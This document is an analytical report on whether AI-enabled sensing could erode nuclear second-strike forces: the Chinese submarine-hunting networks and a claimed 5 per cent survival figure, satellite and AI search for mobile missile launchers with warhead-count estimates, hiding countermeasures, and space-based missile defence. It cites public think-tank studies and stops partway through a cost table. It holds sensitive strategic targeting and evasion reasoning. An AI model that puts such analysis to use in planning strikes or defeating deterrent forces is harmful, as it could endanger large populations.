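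CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reports that China displayed an uncrewed "hunter-killer" at the 2025 Dubai Airshow. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of drones could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable. China could afford to lose many cheap drones in a search, but it would still need to identify a submarine and keep up with it.

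Chinese researchers are also studying seabed mines that would use AI to recognise particular vessels and ignore others. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Intelligentized Naval Mines and U.S. Subsea Access in the Paracel Islands* (2026), they have looked at hiding these mines in places near the Paracel Islands where underwater mountains block sonar. The AI mines are still a concept, but China already has an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones. Like the sensor networks, mines are most useful where China knows submarines must pass.

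Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands US submarine forces, told the hearing that he expects the networks to produce "a narrowing of the stealth margin", especially near narrow passages, rather than a transparent ocean (Seif 2026, *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*). His testimony is not neutral, because he has a reason to stress the threat when asking for more submarines and a reason to sound confident about the nuclear deterrent he is responsible for. But Erickson and Horowitz also think China's progress is greatest close to home.

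### The claim that only 5 per cent of submarines would survive

In 2025 news reports said that a Chinese AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. The claim comes from a paper published that August in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* by a team led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. Chen reported it in English in the South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*.

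The system is meant to help commanders hunt submarines. It combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, other underwater sensors and radar with water temperature and salinity to build a picture of what is happening below the surface. It then recommends where to search and how to respond if the submarine zigzags, stops or releases a decoy. A language assistant turns the results into simple instructions for the crew.

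The 5 per cent survival figure comes from computer simulations in which the system located its target about 95 per cent of the time, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). *Only 5 percent chance of escape* (heise online) reports that surface ships could accurately attack a submarine once the AI had located it. The headline figure therefore assumes that every submarine found is sunk. If the system found 95 per cent of submarines but only 70 per cent of attacks on them succeeded, about a third of the submarines would survive.

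Edward Black, a Royal Navy commander, and Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst, examined the claim in *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They note that the simulation relied on several connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably on detailed data about the target's sound. They think the result supports using AI with layered sensors but does not prove that China has such a system. Because the method needs so much equipment in the water, they expect it to work mainly in areas that China already controls or in narrow passages.

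The simulated hunt also seems to start with the sensors and the submarine in the same area. If helicopters and buoys covered 10,000 square kilometres, and a submarine were equally likely to be anywhere in 30 million, the chance that it was inside the covered area would be one in 3,000. Multiplying by 0.95 gives a chance of detection of about 0.03 per cent. AI may make the final stage of a hunt much more effective, but it would help little if the submarine were outside the area being searched.

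Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could help by processing large amounts of sensor data, but that a fully integrated system seemed optimistic at present. Black and Kaushal nonetheless think China's advances in sensors and quiet diesel-electric submarines could endanger American attack submarines that came to defend Taiwan.

### Near seas and open ocean

Those attack submarines are the American boats that most need to enter waters near China. A Chinese think tank cited by Asia Times counted at least 11 US attack submarines, two cruise missile submarines and one ballistic missile submarine in the South China Sea in 2024. An attack submarine has to approach an invasion fleet to sink it, while a ballistic missile submarine can stay far from China because its missiles could reach Beijing from the coast of Washington state, about 9,000 km away.

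Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, argues that how hard it is to hide a submarine depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American submarines leave port almost directly into the Atlantic or Pacific, but Chinese submarines have to pass through or around the First Island Chain. Black and Kaushal say that many of the chain's gaps are too shallow for them to use safely, and Stefanick notes that China knows of American and Japanese sensors in the exits to the Pacific. A Chinese submarine setting out to hunt an American one would therefore risk detection early in its voyage.

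Some Chinese submarines have been easy to detect. In 2018 the Japanese navy picked up a Type 093A attack submarine near the Senkaku Islands, even though it was probably moving slowly. Newer boats are quieter. Black and Kaushal expect the next class, the Type 095, to be about as good as an improved version of Russia's Akula class, but with a power plant still a generation behind the best. It would be a more dangerous opponent, but would lack the advantage in quietness needed to trail US submarines reliably.

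China could instead try to cover the open ocean with sensors, but it would need about a thousand of them to cover 30 million square kilometres. If all seven Dongjian-class ships were at sea and could each hear a submarine 100 km away, they would cover about 220,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of that area. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once seen everything in a patch of coastal water by layering several kinds of sensor, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

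A network on this scale would be hard to hide. Satellites can spot surveillance ships, and buoys give away their positions when they send data by radio. Seabed sensors are less conspicuous, but in the middle of the Pacific they would need very long cables, or buoys and drones to collect their data. Ships would have to spend years installing and repairing them. The US Navy could follow those ships, study the sensors and learn which areas its submarines should avoid. In a crisis it could also cut the cables.

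Satellites would avoid many of these problems if they could reliably detect deep submarines. Even then, China would need new satellite observations every hour or so and weapons that could reach each submarine in time.

China would find it even harder to track US missile submarines in the Atlantic, where six are based. Brookes expects Chinese submarines to deploy routinely by 2040 to the Indian Ocean, the approaches to the Arctic and "possibly the Atlantic". Unless they began operating in the Atlantic much sooner, China would have to search for the US submarines there mainly with satellites and long-range drones.

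### Ports, bases and an ageing fleet

The best place to find an American missile submarine is outside its base. There are two bases, and satellites can show which boats are in port and when they leave. Submarines from Bangor reach the Pacific through the Strait of Juan de Fuca, which is only about 20 km wide in places. Those from Kings Bay have to cross more than 100 km of shallow continental shelf. A vessel waiting at either exit to follow them would avoid the long, random search needed in the open ocean.

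Brookes says Chinese planners imagine underwater drones that could work alone or in swarms and might target submarines leaving port. Drones could also lay mines near port exits. Both would be serious threats at the start of a war, since they could trap submarines in port or sink those trying to leave, but they would not affect the eight to ten submarines already at sea.

To catch those as well, China would have to start following them earlier. With nine boats at sea and an average patrol of 77 days, a submarine leaves one of the two ports every eight or nine days. China would have to detect every departure for about 11 weeks and keep following every boat, without the US Navy noticing any of the followers. If the Navy discovered one, it might search for others around the rest of the fleet.

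The US Navy has the advantage near its own coast. Armed vessels escort missile submarines between port and the place where they dive. Crews could inspect hulls for tracking devices, and Stefanick considers it very unlikely that an enemy could attach one in port or on the way out. A submarine can also lead a suspected follower past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

Stefanick uses a result from probability theory to show how much sensors near home help the defender. If two searches are random and independent, the chance that one succeeds before the other is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Suppose a Chinese submarine would take 60 days on average to find an American missile submarine, while US sensors would take 20 days to find the Chinese one. The chance that the Chinese submarine succeeds first is

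(1/60) ÷ (1/60 + 1/20) = 0.25

If the United States tripled its rate of detection by adding sensors, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. China could send more submarines, but each would give the US Navy another opportunity to discover the plan.

The age of the American fleet is another weakness. The oldest of the 14 Ohio-class missile submarines entered service in 1984, and the 42-year life the Navy planned for it ends before the first Columbia-class replacement is due. In 2019, Cote put the cost of the new class at about $128 billion, which had already led critics to question whether the submarines were worth buying if new sensors would soon expose them.

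If the Ohio-class boats wear out before their replacements arrive, fewer will be on patrol. With ten boats in service and the same share deployed as today, six or seven would be at sea at a time, carrying about 540 to 630 warheads. That would still be a very large retaliatory force, but China would have fewer boats to find, and an accident or design fault that kept several in port would matter more.

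Ageing could also make the submarines easier to hear. Stefanick stresses that quietness depends on skilled maintenance, because worn machinery and damaged mountings let more sound into the water. Seif wants shipyards to finish repairs faster. Over the next decade, late repairs and deliveries may weaken the American force more than any equipment China places on the seabed.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

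The best evidence that submarines are not always safe is the US Navy's success in following Soviet missile submarines on a large scale. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces tried to trail Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their voyages and be ready to sink them if war came, according to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank.

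Soviet submarines were noisy because their designers had done little to muffle the machinery. Many had to pass through straits to reach the open ocean, so the United States laid SOSUS arrays there, as well as off its own coast. In the Pacific, it placed them around Japan, Korea and Taiwan, and near Alaska and Hawaii. When an array detected a submarine, commanders could send an aircraft, a ship or an attack submarine to find it.

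Nautilus Institute's *Off the beach* describes how American attack submarines detected Soviet missile submarines as they entered international waters, and often earlier, then followed them until they went home. Hundreds of ships and aircraft supported the American submarines. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines, almost twice as many as it has now, as well as allies and bases close to the routes the Soviet boats used.

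The advantage began to fade in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union learned that the Americans could hear its submarines, partly through a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. It obtained technology to make its submarines quieter and kept more of them in protected waters near home. The US Navy responded in the 1980s by sending attack submarines into those waters. CSBA concludes that this approach could not have lasted once the Soviet Union had dozens of quiet attack submarines of its own. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage in quietness over Russia or China.

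China would have to do the same job under much worse conditions. The US submarines are among the quietest in the world and do not have to pass through waters China controls, and China has no base near their ports. Defense One (2020) quotes Cote's judgement that only the United States had the global presence and range of equipment to threaten very quiet submarines. China's navy has grown a lot since then, but Erickson's account of its weakness in distant waters suggests that the judgement still holds.

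Even the successful American campaign was never tested in war. In both world wars, navies reduced their losses to submarines long before they could sink many submarines. An attack that missed could still force a submarine to flee and lose its chance to fire at a convoy. Driving off a missile submarine would achieve much less, because it could still launch from its new position.

The Soviet experience also gives cause for concern, because Moscow did not realise for years how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. A Chinese breakthrough might similarly remain secret, leaving the United States wrongly confident that its submarines were safe. The United States can look for signs that such a breakthrough is possible by hunting its own missile submarines with its attack submarines and newest sensors. Soviet designers could have discovered much of their problem by listening to their own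 boats with better sonar.

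## Finding mobile missiles, and why this threatens China more than the United States

Radar and cameras work far better on land than at sea, so a truck carrying a missile should be easier to find than a submarine. China's 132 mobile launchers account for nearly half of its intercontinental warheads, according to the count by Kristensen and colleagues, and Russia relies on mobile launchers too. An American lead in finding these launchers would endanger both countries' forces. If China had the lead, Russia's launchers would be at risk, but the United States has no missile trucks to find.

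### From a satellite image to a target

The search would begin with satellites, because aircraft cannot fly over China in peacetime and Chinese air defences could shoot them down in a war. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe 21 camera satellites run by the company Planet that can show details half a metre across and photograph a given place about six times a day. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur over land only about 30 per cent of the time.

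Synthetic aperture radar does not have these limits, and because it forms an image, it can show a parked launcher. It can scan a wide strip coarsely or image one spot in detail, but not both at once. Moving-target radar detects the slight change in frequency when a pulse bounces off a moving vehicle, so it misses a launcher that has stopped. The satellite's own speed causes a much larger change, which makes the one caused by the vehicle hard to pick out. A Canadian satellite has still detected cars moving at only 8 km an hour.

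Satellites can also pick up radio signals, and if several receive the same transmission, its rough origin can be calculated. That position could be used to aim a radar satellite for a detailed image, a process called cueing, and software could then compare the vehicles in the image with known launchers. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes radar, cameras and AI as merging into a single targeting system capable of "almost real-time global surveillance".

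AI matters most in sorting the images, since there are far too many for human analysts. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, acknowledges that early algorithms were easy to fool but expects them to improve as they train on more pictures of launchers. Fetter and Sankaran are more cautious, citing a US Air Force program that was trained to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. When it was tested in 2021 on images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but an attacker would still need to know how far to trust the software on unfamiliar images.

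False alarms are a problem here too, because launchers are rare compared with other trucks. Suppose software checked a million heavy trucks, recognised 90 per cent of the 132 launchers among them, and mistook one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag about 119 launchers and 1,000 other trucks. A second look with a different sensor could remove most of the false alarms, but the launchers could move in the meantime.

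### How far a launcher can travel between passes

After a launcher is last seen, the area where it could be hiding grows, as it does for a submarine, but much faster. A launcher moving at 40 km an hour can travel 6.7 km in a 10-minute gap between satellite passes, which leaves about 140 square kilometres to search. The road network reduces this area, because a loaded launcher is too heavy for many tracks and bridges.

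The attacker's ballistic missiles then take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would need hours to reach targets deep inside China. The table gives the minimum number of warheads needed to cover everywhere the launcher could be, assuming for illustration that one warhead would destroy any launcher within 5 km.

| Time from last sighting to explosion | Area | Warheads if the launcher can go anywhere | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
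|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 sq km | 2 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 sq km | 16 | 4 |
| 40 minutes | 2,230 sq km | 29 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 20,100 sq km | 256 | 16 |

Fetter and Sankaran give similar figures of between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off-road.

With a 10-minute gap and a 30-minute flight, an attack on all 132 launchers would take about 790 warheads if each launcher could travel along only one road, and more than 3,800 if the launchers could go anywhere. The entire US stockpile is about 3,700 warheads. Launchers hiding close together would reduce these totals, but the United States would also need warheads for China's silos.

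An attacker whose missiles could change course in flight would need far fewer warheads. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s, but sending them the launcher's new position is harder. The United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, because an enemy might block the signal or use it to divert the warhead. Press quotes an expert who wished that America's enemies would allow such updates, because "we'd be in there in a minute". AI could speed up the design of a better missile, but leaders would still have to trust its radio link during a nuclear war.

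Repeated gaps in coverage are worse for the searcher than a single long one. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), an unsigned research proposal, points out that satellites follow predictable orbits. A launcher crew can therefore hide while a satellite is overhead and drive tens of kilometres before the next one arrives. After a few moves the searcher has lost the launcher, and it stays lost for as long as it can hide. Seeing an empty road lets the searcher rule out some routes, but the uncertainty about where the launcher is keeps growing.

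A disarming strike also requires knowing where all the launchers are at the same time. If the searcher knew where each launcher was 95 per cent of the time, it would still be missing, on average, six or seven of the 132 at any moment. Together, those would carry about nine warheads.

### What the models found

In a 2017 study, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that hiding missiles is getting harder. They summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They note that the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors and much faster data processing. Lieber and Press used mapping data and unclassified models to examine what these advances meant for mobile missiles, with North Korea as their example.

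North Korea is relatively easy to search because it has about one-eightieth of China's area and drones flying outside its airspace can observe part of its territory. Even so, the Stanton proposal argues that the 21 radar satellites in Lieber and Press's analysis would leave significant gaps.

Earlier government work supports that objection. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined four designs for a constellation of radar satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the most capable had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

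The most thorough model of finding and striking mobile missiles is in *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and repeatedly simulated whether they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the searcher's uncertainty grew between detections and calculated how many warheads would cover the remaining area, for both a large arsenal and a smaller one. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He concluded that even such a system was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because the other side could defeat it with cheap countermeasures.

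Cost may not remain a barrier. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85 kg radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the CBO study. But each ICEYE satellite can search only about a hundredth as much ground, so covering the same area would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The main gain is that a hundred small satellites pass overhead much more often than one large one. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of large military space projects by orders of magnitude. Even a tenfold reduction would cut the cost of MacDonald's system to a few tens of billions of dollars, which either the United States or China could afford. The countermeasures are therefore a more lasting obstacle than cost.

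Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated against a Soviet first strike in 1984 and an American one in 2000 or 2010. In every case retaliation was "far from assured". Wu concluded that China had set a very low standard for deterrence, relying on attackers' doubt that they could destroy every Chinese missile.

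China has since built many more launchers and about 350 silos, so Wu's results describe a smaller and more vulnerable force. They still suggest that the United States might have to fear retaliation even if it could track most of China's launchers. Press replies that nearly every other nuclear-armed state has refused to depend on uncertain retaliation, and that China is now giving up its reliance on it too. Both could be right, because a small chance of losing a city may be enough to deter an American president but not to reassure China's leaders.

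### In garrison and on the road

Tracking matters much less if the launchers are still at their bases. Pimpale notes that China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could treat them as fixed targets. AI would add little to such an attack because the bases are already known, although it could help confirm that the launchers were inside.

Putting the mobile force on alert would create activity that satellites could look for, since China would have to take warheads out of storage before sending the launchers out. A launcher is easiest to find as it leaves its garrison, just as an American submarine is easiest to find outside its port. Press writes that unattended ground sensors can detect the vibration, sound or radiation of vehicles near important sites, and can sometimes identify their cargo. An attacker that had planted such sensors near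 the garrisons could start tracking each launcher as it left.

This early stage may be more dangerous than the period after the launchers have dispersed. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that saw its rival preparing to send its forces out might be tempted to attack before they left, even if it could not track them afterwards. China could remove that opportunity by keeping some armed launchers on patrol all the time. But it would have to trust their crews with nuclear weapons in peacetime, and the searcher would have more chances to study how the launchers move and hide.

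Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still find most of the launchers if they got away, but adds that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. He and the more sceptical researchers differ mainly on how well those would work.

### How mobile forces can reply

Moving a missile launcher only when no satellite is watching requires almost no extra resources. Clouds hide the launcher from cameras but not from radar, so the crew has to avoid radar satellites by driving in the gaps between their passes. This works well against a few dozen satellites, but it works badly against several hundred because the gaps may become too short for the launcher to reach its next hiding place.

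Tunnels protect launchers no matter how many satellites an attacker has. CSIS reports that North Korea's missile bases almost always have underground facilities for their launchers, and China has dug tunnels through whole mountain ranges. Tunnels are expensive, but China has already paid for many of them. Because the entrances can't move, an attacker could watch them or try to collapse them with the launchers inside. A tunnel therefore needs several exits, preferably including some that the attacker hasn't found.

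Netting is cheap, but it has to block radar as well as light. In North Korea, a dockside awning hid a submarine from ordinary satellite cameras, but commercial radar images revealed it, as 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) showed. Materials that absorb radar would work better.

Decoys make every part of the search harder. If each of China's 132 launchers had four decoys that the United States could not tell from real launchers, there would be 660 targets. Attacking them all with six warheads each would take 3,960 warheads. False radio traffic is cheaper still. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use AI to make their messages convincing.

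A real launcher can also look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile small enough to fit in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common lorry and weighed about the same. Even with perfect satellite images, an enemy could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. But this disguise might lead an enemy to regard civilian traffic as a target, and guarding a nuclear weapon without an obvious escort would be difficult.

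The hider can attack the software more directly, with markings or shapes designed to make it misclassify images. Researchers have fooled image-recognition systems with altered stop signs. A pattern that fools one system often fools others, so the hider does not need a copy of the attacker's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such tricks. But they found no single trick that worked against every defence, and a launcher crew could not be sure that its markings would fool the latest system.

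Pimpale argues that a state with better AI would win this contest by answering each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from a US think tank, similarly treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. But the searcher may not see the best countermeasures until a war begins. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of the American Patriot missile defence system in 1991. Iraqi missiles unintentionally broke up as they fell, and the debris confused Patriot's software. It took 11 modifications to make the system work. An attacker trying to destroy every Chinese launcher would have no time to make such modifications.

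Jamming radar satellites is also fairly cheap. But a jammer can reveal that something nearby needs protection, so China would have to use jammers around empty areas too. Jamming in peacetime would also let the United States study the signal and adapt.

Attacking the satellites is the riskiest response. The United States might take it as preparation for a nuclear strike, especially if the attack also damaged its warning or communications satellites. An attack would work best against a system of a few large satellites. A constellation of hundreds would keep working after losing some, and its owner could replace the lost ones quickly. SpaceX already launches as many as 60 small communications satellites on one rocket.

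Hiding launchers is easier than finding them, mainly because tunnels and decoys only have to leave the attacker unsure of a few launchers on the day of the attack. If an AI lead gave the United States hundreds of radar satellites, along with missiles that could follow a moving target, it might well destroy most of China's dispersed launchers, but it would be much harder to be confident of destroying all of them.

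### What a lead would give each side

An American lead would give China good reason to protect its forces in other ways. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that US military advances might put strong pressure on China to expand its arsenal or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Glaser and Fetter report that Chinese experts were already distrustful because Washington would not say whether it accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

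Silos are one answer because they do not depend on hiding, but they have become easier to destroy. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. At that rate, firing one warhead at each of China's 350 silos would leave about 35 intact. More silos would force the United States to use more warheads, and putting several warheads on each missile would make the survivors more dangerous. But to save most of its silo missiles, China would have to launch them on warning of an attack. Better American sensors would therefore give China another reason to keep adding silos, warheads and warning systems.

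A Chinese lead would give Beijing much less. China could use the same satellites to look for American bombers that had scattered to other airfields, mobile command posts, and submarines leaving port. Radar would help a lot, because cameras could see the two submarine bases and two of the main bomber bases at the same time for less than 1 per cent of the year. But bombers carry only about a sixth of the deployed US warheads, and a bomber found on a runway could still take off before a missile arrived.

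Satellites designed to find trucks would be of little use against submarines already on patrol, moving slowly at depth. Even if China found and destroyed every dispersed bomber, the United States could still retaliate with those submarines and with any silo missiles that survived or had already been launched.

If the United States built its own road-mobile missiles, it could become more vulnerable to this kind of search. The missiles would still add to the targets China had to destroy, but if China were ahead in finding launchers, the same money might buy more protection at sea.

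## Missile defence against a reduced US retaliation

China would not have to destroy every American submarine if it could shoot down the missiles fired by those it missed. Pimpale thinks missile defence would make a disarming strike viable, since even a well-executed attack would probably miss a few weapons. He finds it implausible that any defence could stop an intact arsenal, but thinks a defence built with much better AI might stop the weapons that survived the strike.

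### How many warheads would get through

The table shows the average number of US warheads that would get through defences of different quality, for a submarine's usual load and for the larger loads it could carry.

| Surviving submarines | Warheads fired | 50% stopped | 90% stopped | 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, usual load | 90 | 45 | 9 | about 1 |
| One, 20 full missiles | 160 | 80 | 16 | about 2 |
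| One, 24 full missiles | 192 | 96 | 19 | about 2 |
| Eight, usual load | 720 | 360 | 72 | about 7 |

Even if the defence stopped 99 per cent of warheads, it would have a 60 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 90 carried by a single submarine (1 − 0.99^90). To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 90, it would need to stop about 99.9 per cent of warheads. A single warhead exploding over a major US city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), and China's largest cities are at least as crowded.

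No country has shown that it can stop long-range missiles at close to these rates. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that Israeli and US defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range missiles in an attack on Israeli air bases. Those missiles flew at about 3 km a second, while intercontinental warheads travel at more than 7 km a second. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* also warns against drawing conclusions from Israel's Iron Dome, which reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it is built for.

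Firing several interceptors at each warhead can improve the chance of stopping it. Pimpale gives each of the 44 American interceptors designed for intercontinental missiles a 55 per cent chance of success. At that rate, three would have a 91 per cent chance of stopping a warhead and six a 99 per cent chance. Firing six at each of 90 warheads would take 540 interceptors. These odds assume that the interceptors fail independently, and firing more of them doesn't help if they all chase the same decoy.

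### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

A defence can attack a long-range missile in three phases of its flight. The first is the boost phase, the three to five minutes when the engines are burning. The missile is bright and easy to see, and a hit that stops its engines early enough keeps all its warheads from reaching their targets, although they may survive the hit and explode wherever they fall. However, an interceptor has to be close by, and an American submarine could fire from almost anywhere in two oceans. China could hardly keep ships or aircraft near every possible launch point, so it would need interceptors in orbit.

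In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That may leave time for more than one attempt to intercept them, and a single base can protect a large region. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere at about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys and exposes the real warheads, but each battery can protect only a small area. In the 1970s the United States built a terminal interceptor called Sprint, which reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Even with Sprint, each large city would have needed several batteries. If China protected only its biggest cities, the United States could target other cities.

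Decoys are the main problem in midcourse. The American Physical Society study, co-chaired by Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains how they work. There is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The side firing the missile can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. It can also vary the shape and temperature of every object, so that the defender has no standard warhead to look for. If each of 90 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defender would face 900 targets and, at six interceptors per target, would need 5,400 interceptors.

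The United States could also blind China's radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and many radars could not track objects in or behind it. US military research in 1963 found that even much smaller and thinner clouds caused tracking errors averaging 4 km, while an interceptor has to hit a warhead about a metre long. American submarine warheads are smaller than a megaton, so their effect would be weaker, but a submarine could spare several warheads for this purpose.

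AI could compare data from many sensors and notice differences between warheads and decoys that human operators would miss. It would have less data to use if the defender had never seen the decoys before. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would vaporise a little of its surface. The recoil would push a light decoy slightly off course but barely move a heavy warhead. Nobody has shown that this works against a real attack. The Pentagon had a programme to put lasers on drones to tell warheads from decoys, but requested no money for it in its 2022 budget.

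The American Physical Society concluded that US defences have little ability to stop even North Korea's fairly simple missiles, and will probably remain that weak for 15 years. Its study did not cover Chinese defences against American missiles. Stopping those would be harder, since the United States has many more warheads than North Korea and much more experience building missiles.

### Why a defence in orbit has to be so large

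An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it is within reach of a given launch point only a small part of the time. Keeping one always within reach takes hundreds or thousands of interceptors. The American Physical Society calculated how many the United States would need against North Korean missiles.

| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
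|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

American Trident and Minuteman missiles both use solid fuel. Solid-fuel missiles take more interceptors to stop because they burn out faster, in about 170 seconds compared with 289 for the liquid-fuel missile. An interceptor would have only about two minutes to reach one. Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would reduce the interceptor's reach by about a third and the area it could cover by more than half. A submarine could give the defence even less time by moving closer to China, because its missiles would then need less speed to reach their targets.

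These numbers hold only if every interceptor works and the other side uses no countermeasures. In the boost phase, each interceptor failure lets through a whole missile, and a Trident carries four or five warheads.

The missiles would be easier to intercept if they came one after another. The study estimates that new interceptors would move into position about every 200 seconds. Pimpale thinks a submarine can fire about one missile a minute, so only about four would launch in that time. At 3,600 interceptors per missile, a constellation of about 14,400 could, in principle, get one shot at every missile from a lone submarine. If two submarines fired together from the same area, the constellation would have to be twice as large.

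### China's defences

China has no publicly known nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Its defence ministry has announced several ground-based midcourse interception tests since 2010, including ones in 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023, and has called them successful. China displayed its HQ-19 interceptor in 2024 and the newer HQ-29 at a parade in September 2025. It has not disclosed how many of these interceptors it has or whether the targets in its tests released decoys. Its large early-warning radars could help track incoming warheads, but would still have to distinguish them from decoys.

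China also appears to be testing interceptors in orbit. Three unnamed people told Reuters that a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile in flight in late October 2026 (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would be the first publicly known test of its kind. Reuters could not determine whether the projectile hit the missile. The sources identified the satellite as Shiyan-33, which China launched in March and described as a scientific mission.

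Outside evidence for the test is suggestive but incomplete. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites, found "minor indications" of unusual behaviour on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to establish a clear link to a weapons test, according to *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026). *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the satellite's path also lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan on 31 October. The Pentagon has said it was aware of the incident.

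If the report is right, China has begun work on the technology a space-based defence would need. But firing one interceptor at a missile whose launch time China knew in advance is much easier than responding to a surprise launch anywhere in the Pacific. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that covering the whole planet would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

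### The American Golden Dome

The United States has published much more about its own plans. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against all kinds of missile attack, later known as Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a more modest first stage in September 2026. By 2028 it would connect existing systems to defend against small states and surprise attacks on leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

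Twelve companies passed the first ground tests for space-based interceptors in 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The United States is not yet known to have tested one in orbit, so China may be ahead on that step.

Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do everything in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of its acquisition cost. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO's design has 7,800 of them, at $22 million each, and could engage ten missiles at once. One Trident submarine carries twice that many. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) says the whole system would still probably fail to stop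 an all-out attack.

Congress may not fund even the cheaper version. In November 2026 a Republican-led committee sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft spending bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

### Could AI make 100,000 interceptors affordable?

Pimpale argues that a country with a large AI lead could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs about a tonne and that launch costs fall to $100 a kilogram, so launching them all would cost $10 billion. He allows another $10 billion to build them, at $100,000 each.

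His rule of thumb is 10,000 interceptors for each missile fired in quick succession, so this constellation could stop ten such missiles. The American Physical Society's ratio of 3,600 raises that to 28. In theory, a constellation of this size could therefore stop every missile from one submarine, or from several that were far apart.

The price is harder to defend. The table compares it with other ways of estimating the cost of 100,000 interceptors.

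| Basis of the estimate | Cost of each | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
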